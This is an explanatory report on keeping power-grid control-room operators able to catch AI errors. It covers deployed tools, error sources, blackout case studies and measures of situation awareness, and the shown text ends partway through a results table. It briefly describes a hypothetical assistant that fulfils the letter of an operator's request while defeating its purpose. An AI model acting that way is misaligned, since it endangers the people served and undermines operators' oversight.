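# Keeping control-room operators able to catch AI errors in power grids

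## How a grid control room works and where AI has entered it

A high-voltage electricity grid carries power from generating stations to cities, factories and local networks. The company that runs it, a transmission system operator, does so from a control room, where operators watch the network on screens around the clock and adjust it remotely. According to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the United States has about 140 main and backup transmission control centres, which take in data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

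AI tools have begun to forecast, sort and recommend in grid control rooms, while the operator is still responsible for what happens. How well this works depends on how reliably the operator can notice a wrong output, work out what is wrong with it and do something else in time. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the job involves.

In North America, a transmission operator looks after the lines and substations of one area, a balancing authority keeps generation matched to demand, and a reliability coordinator oversees a whole region and has final authority over its safety. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules for all of them and has also published a white paper on AI in operations. European companies divide the tasks differently, but the physics is the same and operators' shifts are mostly similar.

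### What operators do in a shift

Operators mainly watch power flow, voltage and frequency. Flow is the power moving through each line and transformer, and the equipment overheats if it carries too much for too long. Voltage has to stay within a set range at every substation. Frequency, 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists other duties, including holding generation in reserve, declaring energy emergencies and restoring the system after a disturbance.

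Under the N-1 rule, the grid must stay within its limits both now and after the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts and each carrying 60. If one trips, the other has to carry all 120, so the operator must bring the total down to 100 beforehand, even though every reading on the screen is still normal. Much of an operator's work is preventing overloads that so far appear only in calculations.

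What the rule requires also changes with events. Once a line is out, operators consider whether the weakened grid could survive the next loss. Wildfires are one example in the western United States, where the California Independent System Operator (the California ISO) acts as reliability coordinator for much of the region under the name RC West. According to its *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026), staff call the local transmission operator when they detect a fire within two miles of major equipment. Where necessary, they also add the simultaneous loss of several threatened facilities to the list of failures the grid has to withstand.

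When a limit is broken, or would be broken after the next failure, the operator picks a remedial action. Cassiadoro and colleagues name three main ones: change how much each generator produces, change the topology (which lines, transformers and busbars are connected to each other), or adjust the load, which in extreme cases means cutting customers off. Operators used all three during the fires of 2025. In western Colorado, they shifted generation and adjusted phase shifters, devices that push power from one path to another. In Utah, where fires forced several lines out, they reconfigured the network and shed some load. Cassiadoro and colleagues found that operators underuse topology changes because their usual software does not work out which switching would help. This is one reason AI developers have focused on topology changes.

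The time operators have to act depends on the problem. They must act immediately when a limit that protects a whole interconnected region is breached. They have about five minutes for a severe frequency deviation and thirty for certain voltage problems. A single large failure can cause several of these problems at once, so operators must decide which to handle first as well as how to fix each one.

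Much of the switching is planned, since equipment has to come out of service for maintenance. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that RC West must process over 500 new requests for generation outages and over 200 for transmission outages a day, and that about 3,000 outages are in force at once. Engineers study outages as early as 120 days ahead and as late as the day itself. For the most critical ones, the transmission operator must still call the reliability coordinator and get spoken approval in the half hour before work starts. Operators throw some switches remotely and arrange much else by phone.

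Written procedures cover much of this, but Cassiadoro and colleagues note that an operator may need several documents for one event, and that some of them conflict. They add that many give only general direction, so the operator has to rely on experience for the rest. Part of that experience is tacit knowledge, which seasoned operators use but have not written down and often could not fully state, such as which substation's readings to distrust on a hot afternoon.

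### The automation operators already depend on

Operators monitor the grid indirectly, through a system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Remote units at substations measure flows, voltages and switch positions and send them to SCADA, which operators also use to send commands back. The measurements are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that appears to carry 58 megawatts while both circuit breakers connecting it show as open. Either a measurement is wrong or the computer's model of the network is out of date.

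A state estimator deals with this by computing the most likely state of the whole grid from imperfect measurements. The textbook version finds the voltages x that minimize the sum of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))²/σᵢ², where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the network model predicts for it, and σᵢ is the measurement's usual error. More accurate meters therefore count for more. Choi and colleagues report that transmission control rooms typically get a solution within 60 seconds and in about 99.9 per cent of cases. At one run a minute, that would leave one or two failed runs a day.

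Contingency analysis applies the N-1 rule to the estimated state. The software simulates the loss of one element, recalculates the flows, lists any limits that would be violated, and repeats the process for the next element. No person could do this by hand on a large grid such as the western North American network, which has more than 11,000 lines in a model that Choi and colleagues describe. The results depend on the accuracy of the network model, and Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that modelling errors produce false alarms or, worse, hide a real problem.

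Operators already have to judge whether a computer's warning is true. Under California's procedures, when the real-time tools indicate that one more failure could set off a cascade, RC West staff have 15 minutes to show that the result is false. If they cannot, they call the transmission operator and begin preliminary measures, such as pausing planned outages. If the software cannot solve a simulated failure at all, staff treat the danger as real unless they can refute it within 30 minutes. Requiring staff to disprove a warning is sensible, but it does not help them catch a danger that the software fails to flag.

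Alarms are the crudest of these tools and perhaps the most troublesome. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators in Texas face about 1,000 alarms on an average day and could have faced more than 100,000 a day in the winter storm of February 2021. Utilities have asked their software suppliers for more than a decade to fix this overload, with little progress. Each operator also has eight monitors on average, besides the large wall displays. The operator has to use all this information to build situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

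Some older automation acts on the grid directly. Automatic generation control continuously adjusts power stations to hold frequency and scheduled exchanges with neighbours, and nobody approves each adjustment. Remedial action schemes trip generators or open lines within moments of a specified failure. One of them splits the western grid in two if the connection between California and Oregon opens. Its designers meant it for rare, unforeseen multiple failures. If fires or outages mean that a single credible failure could trigger the split, RC West's rules call for cutting the flow on that connection to 600 megawatts (the summer limit is 5,100 southbound) and disabling the scheme. As with AI, the operators have to know what the automation assumes, see that the assumption no longer holds, and switch it off in time.

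### AI in the control room at the end of 2026

In 2021, Cassiadoro and colleagues wrote that very little of the research on machine learning for grids had reached a live system. That is no longer true, but most of what has been deployed is used at stages before the operator makes switching decisions.

Forecasting was the first use of AI in control rooms and remains the most advanced. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both update every hour and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven machine-learning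 models, and a neural network produces another forecast for some extreme weather. The tools produce these forecasts without human involvement but don't act on them. The paper discusses a model that would recommend emergency actions to operators, such as shedding load, only as a possibility.

The most substantial publicly described deployment is Genie, which the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI) built to help the California ISO review outage requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* describes how, before Genie, staff in several departments read each request, searched for past cases and operating data, typed figures into the grid software and ran the calculations themselves. Genie's agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks of several steps. In the 2025 pilot, staff tested them one at a time. One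 agent picked out significant keywords in a request, another searched for similar past outages, and another compiled nightly summaries.

Genie is now in production. According to Khuhro, it goes through more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, checks their modelling and market impact, compares them with history and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. One agent answers questions about procedures and cites the documents. Another monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts as conditions change. These tasks run without a person, but reviewers, who see the evidence behind each recommendation, keep the final authority to approve an outage.

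Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, so this is the seller's description, and it measures only speed. The pilot team also chose time as its first measure, according to Latitude Media. Neither account includes how often Genie flags something harmless or misses something dangerous. At a 2026 industry panel where OATI and the California ISO presented the system, someone asked how to test for a critical event that a model misses. Khuhro reports that the answer was to compare AI outputs with classical methods and to keep people in the loop as a second line of defence. Whether people can reliably catch what the model misses still needs to be shown.

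RC West's operators are also getting AI. In May 2026 CAISO told its members that it was testing a tool to monitor whether each balancing authority in the region would have enough capacity the next day. Khuhro describes a live display of capacity margins, which may be the same tool or a similar one. The display informs operators but does not dispatch anything.

Congestion occurs when a line or transformer carries, or is forecast to carry, more than its limit allows. Managing it is the natural place to use software that recommends actions. The Dutch grid company TenneT uses one such tool, GridOptions, to look for switching options that could relieve congestion, and the operator makes the choice.

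Alarm assistants are at an earlier stage. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) offers a public demonstration of one called aLLarMa. A user types a question in plain English, and the tool returns a table, a network diagram and an explanation from a language model, which is longer for novices and shorter for experts. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions. EPRI (2026) states that the design keeps operational data apart from the language model and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning false information presented as fact. The presentation includes no test results for this. Some scepticism seems fair, because Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, on the same panel as OATI, reported that language models had produced classes of grid data that do not exist.

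The best-known research system is eGridGPT, from the US laboratory formerly called NREL and now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). NREL described it in its first report as the first research effort to apply language models to control-room decisions. A language model would run the specialist programs that operators now run separately. If an operator asked about stability, for instance, the model would write a short program to fetch the right files and start a stability simulation. If the simulation showed cascading outages, the model would write another program to look for a change in generation or switching that prevents them. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that follows live data, would then test the remedy before the operator sees it as an option.

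NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists uses that include studying 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour and helping with floods of 1,000 alarms an hour. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard running on an AI model hosted on the user's own premises. But Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) identifies three obstacles: confidentiality agreements restrict access to training data, extreme events may be unlike anything the AI was trained on, and the model gives probable answers even though the grid obeys physical laws.

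Agents that run whole grid studies are close behind, though so far they are more for engineers than for control-room operators. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes work at RTE, the French transmission system operator, that connected language-model agents to RTE's internal simulation software. A planning agent turns a request, such as an N-1 analysis after a given line is disconnected, into a list of steps. Once the user approves the plan, other agents carry it out in the simulator. The user then reviews the summary and can have the agents repeat the work. In preliminary tests, an agent completed such an analysis on standard test networks and on real-size RTE grids. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the agent gets the analysis right, and they list several problems to solve before operational use.

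A full security analysis produces more output than a language model can take in, so the server filters out limit violations that it classes as non-binding before passing the results to the agent. The complete results remain available on request, but a user who relies on the summary depends on the filter as well as the agent. In EPRI's Raphson, a similar assistant for planning studies, the engineer approves a scope of work, and agents then configure the simulations, fix simple model faults and write the report.

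News from the autumn of 2026 suggests wide interest in AI but few new tools for control-room operators. PJM, which runs the largest US power market, held a summit in October on applying AI to its own work (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). National Grid has an in-house assistant, GridGPT, that analyses data and summarises documents for staff (Utility Analytics Week, 2026, *Building a Utility-Native AI Platform with National Grid’s GridGPT*). Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up studies of new connections, but this is planning work, months or years removed from control-room operations. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

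Regulators and specialists have begun to worry about the AI that utilities already use. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators warned in September that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities would be unable to piece together "what an AI system read, what it did and why". If that is right, many of them would struggle to explain an AI error even afterwards, without time pressure.

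### Three roles for AI

These tools differ more in how much they leave to the operator than in their algorithms. Some supply a forecast, a summary or a list of options, and the operator makes every decision. ERCOT's forecasts, aLLarMa and Genie are all of this kind. In a second arrangement, the AI and the operator build a solution together, each proposing and correcting, as in the loop that Picault and Goubet envisage and in much of what eGridGPT is meant to do. In a third, the AI carries out its own decisions while a person watches and can step in. None of the AI tools above opens breakers or adjusts generators this way. Automatic generation control has worked similarly for decades, but it follows fixed rules.

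Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, similarly distinguish between agents that support operators, agents that augment existing automation and agents that take over parts of the process. They survey power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and find human oversight of agents inadequate in all of them.

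A tool described as "assisting" can do more of the work than the label suggests. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting a machine does. Genie takes no action and leaves the decision to a reviewer, but it does a large share of the sensing and analysing every night, before anyone arrives. Its report shows the reviewer what it flagged and why. To find what it failed to flag, the reviewer would have to read some 500 requests by hand, which is the work Genie was bought to reduce.

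## How an AI error reaches the operator and what catching it takes

To catch an AI error, an operator has to compare the output with information that the error has not affected. This can be hard because the tools in a control room share data. If SCADA has the wrong status for a line, the state estimator, the contingency analysis and any AI tool that draws on them may all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The evidence that would expose an error depends mostly on where the error came from.

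### Where errors come from

The most common cause of an AI error is stale or wrong input data. For example, a line that tripped ten minutes ago still appears in service, a meter is stuck, or someone entered the wrong limit. The AI may then give dangerous advice even though it is working as designed. To catch the error, the operator needs evidence from a separate source, such as a meter at the far end of the line, the switching log, or a phone call to the substation.

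A calculation's inputs include its assumptions, and these can be wrong. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 and the others described below were not AI failures, but they show what operators can see when their tools mislead them. The Spanish transmission system operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), stated that its calculations for 28 April had assumed that all generators would meet their voltage-control obligations, and that some had not. Red Eléctrica has an obvious interest in this account, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission system operators, also lists generators that diverged from the requirements. To spot this, operators would have needed a live comparison of required and actual reactive power, the part of the power flow that does no useful work but largely sets the voltage. According to pv magazine, the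 investigators found that the operators had no such display.

An AI tool can also receive correct data about a grid state unlike anything in its training data. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a design paper from RTE, compares the deep learning of the time to fast human intuition, which recognises patterns but does not reason about causes. It also notes that the grid's behaviour now shifts even within a year, so familiar remedies may stop working. This affects experienced operators as well as models. The best independent evidence is usually a physical simulation, because the equations for power flow still hold in unfamiliar conditions. RTE's operators already test their own decisions this way. But a simulation needs correct inputs, and one that computes only steady flows will miss fast effects such as oscillations.

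Confidence warnings are another possible safeguard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed grid agent that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. This would help when the agent's confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions, but the operator would get no warning if the agent were confident and wrong. The warning also comes from the same system as the recommendation, so it is not independent evidence.

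Sometimes the data and the calculation are right, but the objective omits something operators care about. Marot and colleagues warn that an assistant could misunderstand what its user wants, and they use the term "perverse instantiation" for fulfilling the letter of a request in a way that defeats its purpose. If an operator asks for the fewest switching steps that will clear an overload, the assistant's plan might leave a hospital on a single line or use a breaker that the maintenance crew distrusts. Either plan would pass a simulation because the flows stay within limits. The evidence of the problem is in the outage schedule, procedures and operators' tacit knowledge.

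An objective can also easily omit an action's later effects. According to Marot and colleagues, existing grid tools evaluate one moment at a time, and operators have to work out the later consequences themselves. A switching action that relieves a line at noon may leave no good option for the evening peak. An operator could discover this by simulating the plan against the forecast.

A missed warning is probably the hardest error to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to check. An empty list of alerts looks the same whether the grid is healthy, the tool has crashed or the model has misjudged the danger. A regular signal that the tool is running would help operators notice a crash, but not a misjudgment. To catch a misjudgment, someone has to look at the grid unprompted, run a second method, or take seriously a call from outside the control room.

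Language models add invented facts, which in a control room might be a step that is not in the procedure or a past outage that never happened. The operator can check the claim by opening the original document or database record, if the tool cites its source. A citation is useful only if someone follows it and the page supports the claim. Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that utilities cannot audit are holding back wider use of AI.

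### A wrong line status, step by step

This example, with invented numbers, shows how little information an operator may have to catch an AI error. Four identical parallel lines together carry 540 megawatts, and each has a limit of 300. An AI tool proposes opening one of them. Its network model shows all four in service, but one is already out.

| | Lines in service | Flow per line now | After opening one line | After one further loss |
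|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's network model | 4 | 135 MW | 180 MW | 270 MW |
| Actual grid | 3 | 180 MW | 270 MW | 540 MW |

The proposal satisfies the N-1 rule in the AI's figures, because no line would exceed its 300-megawatt limit even after another failure. On the actual grid, opening a line leaves two lines carrying 270 megawatts each, which is below the limit, so no alarm sounds. If one of those lines fails, the other has to carry 540 megawatts, 180 per cent of its limit.

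The grid was secure before anyone followed the recommendation. Three lines each carried 180 megawatts, so losing one would have put 270 on each of the other two. Following the recommendation creates the danger, and rerunning the contingency analysis would not reveal it if that software uses the same line status.

Suppose the operator has a live reading from only one of the lines. The only early cue is that it shows 180 megawatts instead of 135, which breaks no limit. But 180 is also the flow the AI predicts after the switching, so an operator in a hurry could mistake the reading for confirmation.

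An operator who notices the difference has to explain it. The meter may be faulty, a line may be out, or the total flow may have risen to 720 megawatts across four healthy lines. In that last case, opening a line would leave 240 megawatts on each of the others, and 360 after a further loss, so the proposal would still be unsafe. Two of the three explanations rule out the switching, so unless the operator can show that the meter is wrong, it makes sense to wait and call the substation.

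The operator gets a second chance to catch the error after the switching, when the meter reads 270 instead of the predicted 180. Closing the line again would restore security if the next failure has not already happened.

### Three steps to catching an error

In this example the operator has to compare the recommendation with independent evidence, realise that the difference matters, and stop or reverse the switching before the next loss. As a formula:

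P(caught) = P(checks) × P(recognises, given a check) × P(acts in time, given recognition)

Utilities have published little data for estimating these probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose operators check half of the wrong recommendations, recognise the error in 80 per cent of those checks, and act in time in 90 per cent of the cases they recognise. They then catch 36 per cent of the errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the tool makes 20 recommendations a day and 1 per cent are wrong, it makes 73 errors a year, and about 47 get past the operators.

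The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so the weakest step matters most. With perfect recognition alone, about 40 errors a year would still get through, and with perfect action alone, about 44 would. Raising the rate of checking from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut the number to about 26. The weakest step could be different in another control room. Better displays will not do much for operators who have no time to respond, and more staff may not help if they all look at the same wrong data.

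The three factors also affect one another. If a company orders its operators to check all 20 recommendations, they may check each one less carefully, which lowers recognition. At these rates, an error appears about every five days, and because crews rotate, each operator encounters one even less often. Long runs of good advice can encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong.

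Two people who check independently and each catch 36 per cent of errors would together catch 1 − 0.64², or about 59 per cent. If both rely on the same faulty screen, the second person could add almost nothing.

A silent failure produces no recommendation to check, so P(checks) becomes the chance that someone looks for trouble without a prompt. The 20 recommendations a day do not include these cases.

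How early an operator must act depends on the remedy. Marot and colleagues note that operators can switch lines quickly but may need hours to start a power station. An operator might therefore recognise a problem early enough to reconnect a line but too late to start a power station.

### Silent failures in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. The software that failed was conventional, but the people who relied on it got no warning of the failure. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, uses phone transcripts and interviews to reconstruct what operators believed at the time.

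The local utility was FirstEnergy, and its reliability coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator began producing results with too much error, because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results by 13:07. While working on the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

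MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02, and its status did not reach MISO's model automatically. When an engineer identified it as the likely problem at 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly replied that the line was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line included, until the operator called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learned that it was out. Only that call provided independent evidence of the line's status, although the operator's memory had seemed to. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

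The estimator's failure to solve at least showed that something was wrong, but another MISO tool, which monitored important groups of lines, gave no sign of its error. When FirstEnergy's Harding–Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, the tool kept the line in its model, as in the four-line example. It therefore predicted that losing the Hanna–Juniper line next would cause no overload, when that loss would actually have pushed a third line past its emergency limit. Hanna–Juniper tripped 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin.

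FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the system had no alarm to warn operators that it had stopped working. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that all its processes were running, and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the control room whether they were working again.

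The operators had other clues in the control room. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds while the servers were down. Paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid values. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed the charts. Most of the SCADA data remained accurate throughout, so the operators could have seen the true state of the lines if they had known to look.

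FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. Three major lines tripped between 15:05 and 15:41, each after touching an overgrown tree. None was carrying more than its emergency limit. Meanwhile, people outside the control room kept calling, including staff at American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility that shared a line with FirstEnergy.

| Time | Outside cue | Response at FirstEnergy |
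|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP reports that the shared line tripped and reconnected | Operators see no sign of it, and do not pursue it after discussing the call at 14:51 |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again with confirmation from equipment on site | An operator answers that there are no alarms, so there is no problem |
| 15:35 onwards | Two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre report disturbances | Operators suspect trouble, but on someone else's system |
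| 15:42 | The Perry nuclear plant reports more voltage swings | An operator tells computer staff that they have "something seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | A tree crew reports a fault but names the wrong line; AEP reports that the shared line is now out | The named line still shows flow, which adds to the confusion; operators confirm that the shared line's breakers are open |
| 15:56 | PJM warns of an overload on the Sammis–Star line | Operators cannot confirm it and suspect that AEP has lost equipment |

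FirstEnergy's operators checked the first reports against their own alarms, which had failed. An operator checked the actual position of the breakers only after AEP reported that the shared line was out for good, and this confirmed the outage. AEP had been sceptical too, deciding at 15:20 to treat its own equipment's record of the earlier trip as a "fluke".

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) faults FirstEnergy's operators for failing to suspect the alarm system for more than 90 minutes, although no new alarms had arrived. The criticism is fair, but missing alarms are hard to notice in a busy room. The task force puts more weight on how the room worked, which seems the more useful explanation. No one person had all the evidence that the control room had received. Operators with different clues sat in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, and no wall map of the network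 showed which lines were out.

The slow start left the operators little time to act once they understood part of the problem. The Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57, some 24 minutes after the "seriously sick" call, which started the wider cascade. According to the task force's modelling, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented that trip. Later, preventing it would have required cutting 1,500 megawatts. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely, and it never declared an emergency.

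Operators who recognised a problem did not always choose the right remedy. AEP had seen that the shared line was overloaded and at 15:35 asked PJM to prepare a 350-megawatt reduction in scheduled power transfers. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so operators stopped to confirm why this one was so large. The line tripped while they were still discussing it. According to the task force, the reduction would have had little effect anyway, because most of the flow was serving local customers.

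### Faults that leave no time to act

How long an operator has to respond to a failure depends on how it spreads. Overheating can be fairly slow. In 2003, one smaller Ohio line held for over 20 minutes while heavily overloaded, at times carrying 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. Failures that spread through protection equipment or a collapse of voltage or frequency can be much faster. Once one of these has begun, the operator has effectively no chance of acting in time, so they have to catch the error beforehand, while the grid still looks normal.

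Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 left operators almost no time to act. According to the official fault study, *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), protection equipment disconnected both circuits of a major line carrying about 1,800 megawatts, although the line had no fault. The grid split in two, and the southern part collapsed about five seconds later. The northern part lasted about four minutes, perhaps long enough for someone to notice the trouble but hardly long enough to diagnose it. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation from the country's grid coordinator, states that the system had met the N-1 rule beforehand, but that rule does not cover losing two circuits at once.

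The operators had no warning either. The failure occurred during work on the protection equipment's communications. AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025) reports the grid coordinator's statement that the line's owner had neither told its dispatch centre about the work nor obtained a permit. Had they known, the operators might at least have asked whether the work could wait until the line was carrying less power.

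The blackout also removed some of the evidence operators needed for recovery. Transelec's *Comunicaciones durante el evento ocurrido en el SEN el 25 de febrero* (2025), a letter from one of the largest transmission companies, reports that the backup power for its control systems failed. The company lost SCADA from 15:16 until 17:39. Its direct phone lines failed too because they depended on the same building's power, which made them a poor independent check on the screens. Staff used mobile and satellite phones and operated substations on site. Transelec denies that these failures delayed the restoration of power, while Velar states that they did. Transelec had its own conduct to defend, but the coordinator was not neutral either.

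In Spain, operators did see trouble and respond to it. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two periods in the half hour before the collapse when power oscillated back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised voltages in Spain. At 12:32 the main network's voltage was below 420 kilovolts, the usual European upper limit, so the readings looked acceptable even though the margin was thin, as in the four-line example.

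Voltages then rose quickly. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Operators still had some shunt reactors available, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. They had disconnected some of these minutes earlier, when voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time. The investigators recommend automatic control of these reactors and a real-time display of how much reactive power is in reserve.

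## Situation awareness when a machine recommends or acts

In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had mostly accurate data on their screens while three major lines tripped, but did not realise what was happening. Situation awareness takes more than available data, because an operator can perceive a change without understanding it or projecting what comes next.

In the earlier example of four parallel lines, perceiving means noticing that the meter reads 180 megawatts. Understanding means realising that a line may be out, because the AI's network model predicts 135. Projecting means working out that opening another line would leave the grid one failure away from a severe overload.

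### How an operator falls out of the loop

An operator who plans a switching action without AI has to read the flows, check which outages are in force and simulate the result. Afterwards, they see whether the flows changed as expected. These steps serve one decision, but they also keep the operator's picture of the grid up to date.

A tool that scans the data and proposes an action removes much of this work. The operator has less reason to look at individual readings and probably looks at them less often. The operator also learns less from the outcome. Someone who predicted a flow of 180 megawatts will notice when the meter shows 270, but someone who accepted a recommendation without predicting anything may not be surprised by either number. The operator's picture of the grid goes out of date, possibly without the operator noticing.

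An operator's outdated picture of the grid does little harm while the tool works. If the tool fails, the operator has to notice, work out what is in service, what has changed and what the tool has already done, and only then choose a remedy. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who have spent long periods monitoring suddenly become essential when the automation fails and an alarm sounds. An outdated picture can lower all three probabilities in the earlier formula for catching errors. The operator may see nothing odd enough to check, may accept a wrong recommendation because it fits what they already believe, and may run out of time to act while rebuilding the picture.

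Automation that acts by itself can also delay the discovery of a fault. Suppose a power station gradually loses 300 megawatts of output. Automatic generation control raises the output of other stations to compensate, so the frequency hardly moves and the operator may see nothing unusual. When those stations reach their limits, the frequency starts to fall, and the operator takes over after the reserves are gone. An operator balancing the system by hand would probably have become suspicious after a few adjustments.

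When software only recommends actions, the operator still carries out each step and so has at least a chance to check it. Finding out how often operators do check requires measuring their awareness.

### Three ways to measure awareness

The cheapest method is to ask people how aware they were. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), operators give ten ratings after a task, usually from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), four the attention they had available (S), and three their understanding (U). The usual overall score is

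SART = U − (D − S)

People cannot report what they failed to notice, so an operator who knows less can score higher. Suppose one operator has missed the outage in the four-line example and thinks the shift is quiet. They rate each demand item 2, each attention item 4 and each understanding item 5, which gives 15 − (6 − 16) = 25. A colleague who has seen the odd reading and is worried rates each demand item 5, each attention item 4 and each understanding item 4. That gives 12 − (15 − 16) = 13, about half the first operator's score.

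The situation present assessment method (SPAM) asks operators questions while they work, with their screens still visible. Researchers usually time the answers, reasoning that someone who is following events already knows the answer or knows where to find it. The method suits control rooms, where nobody memorises thousands of readings. But a question can draw attention to something the operator had overlooked, and it adds work at a busy moment. Quick answers can also be wrong. If a faulty network display wrongly shows all four lines in service, an operator asked how many are in service might glance at it and promptly say four.

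In the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask operators about the current state of the grid. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record, so an operator's confidence doesn't affect the score. SAGAT is the most objective of these methods, but it partly tests memory. An operator who remembers few values but can find any of them in two seconds may score poorly. The freeze also interrupts the work, and SAGAT can't be used during live operation because a real grid can't be paused.

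A good awareness score does not show that an operator would catch an AI error. The direct test is to plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people reject it, which researchers who study control-room AI do not always do.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI advice on people running a simulated formaldehyde plant and measured their speed, workload and awareness. The 48 participants were volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with no real experience as control-room operators. All of them had on-screen procedures for the plant's 80 alarms, and 25 also had a box showing AI suggestions.

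Each participant handled three faults. In scenario 1, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into the methanol tank failed and the pressure dropped, so the participant had to set the flow by hand to keep the tank from imploding. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed. The backup took two minutes to start, so the participant also had to slow a pump to limit the fall in pressure. In scenario 3, which was harder, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a field operator could repair the fault, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until then.

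The AI combined two methods. A probability model linked readings, possible faults, available actions and the costs of accidents. It signalled a possible fault when readings e₁, e₂ and so on were less likely to occur together than their separate probabilities implied:

log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)] > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 90 per cent of the time and the flow is low 10 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 9 per cent of the time. If they coincide only 1 per cent of the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio (0.09/0.01) is 2.2, and the model searches for a fault that would explain the combination. It then forecasts the next ten minutes and compares the expected costs of different actions.

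The probability model produced a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement-learning agent, which had learned by trial and error in the simulator, picked an exact value, such as 5.6. If the agent's value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. This sensibly guards against a bad value from the agent, but it would not help if the probability model had diagnosed the wrong fault.

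The participants with AI advice were much faster in the two simpler scenarios. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had timing data for 21 people in each group:

| Mean time in seconds | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 2, reaction | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 3, reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Scenario 1, response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
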